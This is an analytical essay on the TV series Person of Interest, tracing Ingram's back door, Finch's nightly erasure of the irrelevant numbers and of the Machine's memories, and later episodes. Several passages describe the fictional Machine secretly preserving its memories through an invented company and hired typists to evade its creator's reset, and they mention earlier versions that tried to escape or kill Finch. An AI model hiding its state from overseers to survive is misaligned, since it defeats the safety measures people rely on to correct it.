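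Ingram says he has no idea. In the dialogue on IMDb's *Person of Interest (TV Series)*, he calls the operating system a black box and tells Weeks it doesn't need to be aimed at anyone, because it "already watches every target". He also argues that if no human sees what the Machine sees, nobody has violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Weeks threatens to reconsider the price, but Corwin explains that Ingram is charging one dollar, which leaves Weeks with nothing to bargain with. DuPont charged the government the same for its work on the Manhattan Project, as Person of Interest Wiki points out.

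Finch, whom Ingram passes off as an IT technician, follows the meeting through the Machine, which warns him that Weeks is a threat. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Super*, Weeks has been trying to hack into the Machine through the NSA's data feeds. So by the time Ingram confronts Finch in 2007, Finch has already caught a senior official trying to take control of the Machine.

Finch also explains how the Machine found Kurzweil. It identified 18 receipts from one petrol station. On three of those occasions, the same car had been at the station two hours earlier. The car was registered to the wife of a Turkish oil executive, who had once paid for plane tickets used by a suspect in the 1994 bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires. An official might well have ignored this evidence, and an innocent man could have bought petrol there.

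The flashbacks in "No Good Deed" (May 2012) take place in 2009, on the eve of the Machine's handover to the government. When Finch mentions the lives it has saved, Ingram corrects him, saying it has saved "relevant" lives. He adds that everyone is relevant to someone, a line he repeats in the series, and that Finch would know this if he had someone in his own life. He thinks Finch has spent too many years watching other people on monitors.

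Ingram then meets Corwin in a bar and remarks that only eight people know about the Machine. She is shocked, because she knows of only seven (the eighth is presumably Finch). MetaFilter's recap describes Ingram as shaken by her behaviour. He asks Finch what they will do if the government misuses the Machine, and Finch replies that they have to trust it and that a back door could compromise it. In the early hours of the next morning, Ingram restarts the Machine alone and adds a program called Contingency.

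Ingram seems to have had two reasons for building this back door. He asked Finch about misuse by the government, but the program he wrote sends out the irrelevant numbers.

### Ingram's death

"Zero Day" and "God Mode", the last two episodes of the second season, aired in May 2013. Their flashbacks show that by 2010 Ingram is trying to rescue people himself, working from a library that Finch bought after the 2008 crash. He is a software executive in late middle age with no training for this, and according to Doux Reviews, his things include an ice pack and what look like painkillers.

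Finch discovers the back door on 13 September, according to Person of Interest Wiki, and tells Ingram that they shouldn't play God. Yet Finch himself had decided whose murders the Machine would report. He tries to delete the program but can't, so he suspends it and removes Ingram's access. One last number, Ingram's, appears just before Finch switches off the monitor, but neither man sees it.

Finch later returns to the library to warn Ingram that the government is killing people who know about the Machine. The engineer who led its reassembly has been missing for a month. Ingram plans to tell a reporter everything at a ferry terminal the next day. He asks Finch to help the people on the irrelevant list, but in MetaFilter's account Finch only wants to help Ingram. Three years earlier Finch had refused to put "somebody" before "everybody", but he does so now that he knows the person in danger.

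On 26 September 2010, a government assassin named Hersh ties a captured suicide bomber to the steering wheel of the bomber's van and leaves it at the dock. The bomb explodes as Ingram walks over to meet Finch, killing Ingram and giving Finch the injuries that make him limp in "Ghosts". Finch lets his fiancée, Grace, believe he is dead because government agents are watching her.

That night Finch asks the Machine whether it knew. As it begins its midnight erasure, he sees that Ingram was the last irrelevant number it registered before the back door was shut down. He turns the back door on again, and later changes it to send him coded book titles by payphone. The books' library classification numbers make up a Social Security number. He is using this system when he hires Reese in 2011.

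Reese learns part of this history in "God Mode", when he opens a safe in the library and finds photographs of the first people Ingram tried to save using the numbers Finch wanted erased. One of them is Jessica Arndt, whose death Finch had used to recruit Reese.

The Machine classed Ingram as irrelevant, which is strange because Finch built it to report attacks like the van bombing at the ferry terminal. The most likely explanation is that it detected the threat early, when it may have found only a plan to kill one man. If the wiki's dates are right and Finch shut down the back door on the day he found it, this was 13 days before the explosion, and Ingram and Finch would have had that long to act on a warning.

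### How far the story vindicates Ingram

The writers gave that last number to Finch's best friend rather than a stranger, which makes a strong scene but doesn't show that Finch reasoned badly in 2007. They could just as easily have written a story in which one of Ingram's rescues exposes the Machine, Congress shuts it down and terrorists carry out an attack it would have stopped. Finch had to choose without knowing what would happen.

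The plot partly supports Finch. He was right that secrecy was a matter of life and death, though he had expected exposure to end the programme, not lead to a series of murders. Ingram is killed because he is about to talk to a reporter, and other people at the ferry die with him.

Finch's change of mind doesn't show that the deletion was wrong either. He already knew that people on the list were dying, and he learned from the bombing only that one of them was his friend. He may have dropped the policy simply because he was grieving. Ingram would reply that Finch finally understood what "relevant to someone" meant, and that he had been able to defend the rule for so long only because he didn't know any of the victims.

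But the story shows that Finch, who treated the government as a protector with limited interests, never considered that it might be the murderer. Relevant numbers go to the government, and sending them there can't protect anyone the government wants dead. Even if the Machine had classed Ingram as relevant, his name would have gone to the people planning to kill him. He could have been warned only through the irrelevant list, which Finch had cut off.

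Finch also overlooked the risk that one of the few people who knew about the irrelevant numbers would refuse to ignore them, though he had weighed the risk of acting on them. Ingram secretly altered the Machine, went out alone to stop killers and finally decided to tell the press. If Finch had agreed in 2007 to send an occasional careful warning, Ingram might have had no reason to do any of this.

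Finch's objection to back doors was sound, but he had built one himself. He had programmed the Machine to call a particular payphone after a catastrophic crash and give whoever answered full access for 24 hours. Doux Reviews called this "a stupid plan". It could have given an enemy the whole Machine, while Ingram's back door gave away only names. In "Zero Day", a private intelligence company called Decima Technologies uses a virus to force the crash so that its own people can take the call.

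### The memory deletion

"Zero Day" also reveals that Finch programmed the Machine to delete its own memories every night at midnight and restart 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the relevant numbers. This is separate from the nightly deletion of the irrelevant list, and it removes what the Machine has learned about itself and everyone else.

Finch's reasons are different too. He had built the Machine to protect everyone, but it was starting to care about him in particular. He explains in "Zero Day" that it had "imprinted" on him, like a child on a parent. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* describes how it had begun to protect him and had even arranged for him to meet Grace.

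"B.S.O.D.", the first episode of the final season, shows Finch making this decision in flashbacks set in 2006. CBS broadcast the episode on 3 May 2016. Finch tells Ingram that a computer thinking 100,000 times faster than the cleverest human would be a potential threat, and that people would be foolish to expect to control it. If it ever came to see them as a danger, it could wipe them out. Eclipse Magazine quotes this speech at length. Finch says that letting the Machine grow beyond what he programmed is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

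Ingram thinks the deletion is cruel, because "memories make us who we are". He also argues that the Machine can do good, according to TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 1*. When the Machine discovers the deletion code, it asks how it will learn from its mistakes and how it will remember the man who made it. Finch has reason to take the second question personally, because his father had Alzheimer's disease and lost his memory years before he died. Finch runs the code anyway. At midnight the Machine forgets him, and he begs it to say something. It says hello and asks whether he is its administrator.

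Finch has better grounds for this rule than for erasing the irrelevant numbers. An earlier episode, "Prophets", reveals that he built 43 versions of the Machine. One learned to care about people, and the other 42 tried to escape, to kill him or to destroy other versions. He had seen this danger himself, but he was guessing when he predicted that warning intended murder victims would expose the Machine.

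Person of Interest Wiki dates the deletion of both the irrelevant numbers and the Machine's memories to 2006, citing "B.S.O.D." for each, but "Ghosts" sets the argument about the irrelevant list in 2007. Both dates could be right if Finch wrote the rule for deleting the numbers a year before Ingram found out about it. However, the Eclipse Magazine and TV Fanatic accounts of "B.S.O.D." mention only the memories, so the wiki may have merged the two decisions.

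A restart that keeps only the core code and the relevant numbers would also erase the irrelevant ones, without a separate rule. But Finch couldn't defend the deletion as necessary to keep the Machine under control, because he made an exception for the relevant numbers every night and could have done the same for the others.

### How the Machine keeps its memories

The memory deletion doesn't work as Finch intended. In "Zero Day" he and Root (Amy Acker), a hacker who wants to set the Machine free, visit an office where people are typing meaningless strings of characters into computers. The Machine hired them online through the company of Ernest Thornhill, a businessman it invented. Every night it prints out its memories in encrypted form, and the next day the staff type them back in. Root is appalled by the deletion and tells Finch, "You killed it every night." Mark Oshiro took the retyping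 to be a defence against the virus, which the Machine could hardly fight if it forgot the attack each night.

One reader of Doux Reviews worked out that a single terabyte would fill more than 200 million pages and need about two million typists working around the clock. So the Machine must have saved only what mattered most. Another reader asked how it knew each morning that it had memories to recover, which the episode doesn't seem to explain.

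The midnight reset was meant as a safety measure, but it left Finch worse informed. He thought the Machine was never more than a day old, when it had set up a company and hired staff without his noticing. He therefore couldn't rely on the reset to stop it from making long-term plans. The Machine did this to survive and kept sending out numbers, so the deception doesn't confirm his fear that it would turn on people.

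Finch gives up the rule after Samaritan, a rival AI that Decima has brought into service for the government, nearly destroys the Machine. In "B.S.O.D." he rebuilds it on a cluster of 300 PlayStation 3 consoles, having sworn not to make the same mistake again. The new version no longer deletes its memories or the irrelevant numbers. SciFi Empire (2025) suggests that the memory wipe may have been sound when Finch introduced it but left the Machine at a disadvantage against Samaritan. On that view, Finch was responding to a new danger and had not necessarily been wrong in 2006.

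The change nearly gets Reese killed in the next episode, "SNAFU". The rebuilt Machine remembers everything but can't tell past from present, so it treats the violence in its friends' pasts as current, classes them as threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch corrects it by showing it pictures of the people it has helped to save, many of whom his old rule would have deleted from its memory.

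### From crime series to science fiction

In "Ghosts", Finch and Ingram treat the Machine as a tool when they argue about it, and the midnight rule can harm only the people on the list. Later episodes make the Machine a victim too. The science fiction novelist Peter Watts described this shift in an April 2015 essay, a year before "B.S.O.D.". He had given up on the series after a month because it reduced the Machine to "a fortune-cookie dispenser" that supplied each week's clue. He returned after friends and scientists insisted that the show improved.

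Watts found most of the first two seasons formulaic, but thought the early flashbacks were far more interesting than the plots around them. A scene at the start of the second season won him over. In it, the Machine speaks to Reese in single words cut from recordings of different people, which persuaded Watts that the writers wanted to portray an intelligence that wasn't human. By 2015 he considered the series perhaps the best exploration of artificial intelligence he had seen, and he counted the Machine's nightly death among the show's surprisingly tragic revelations. He still complained that almost every episode had a victim of the week.
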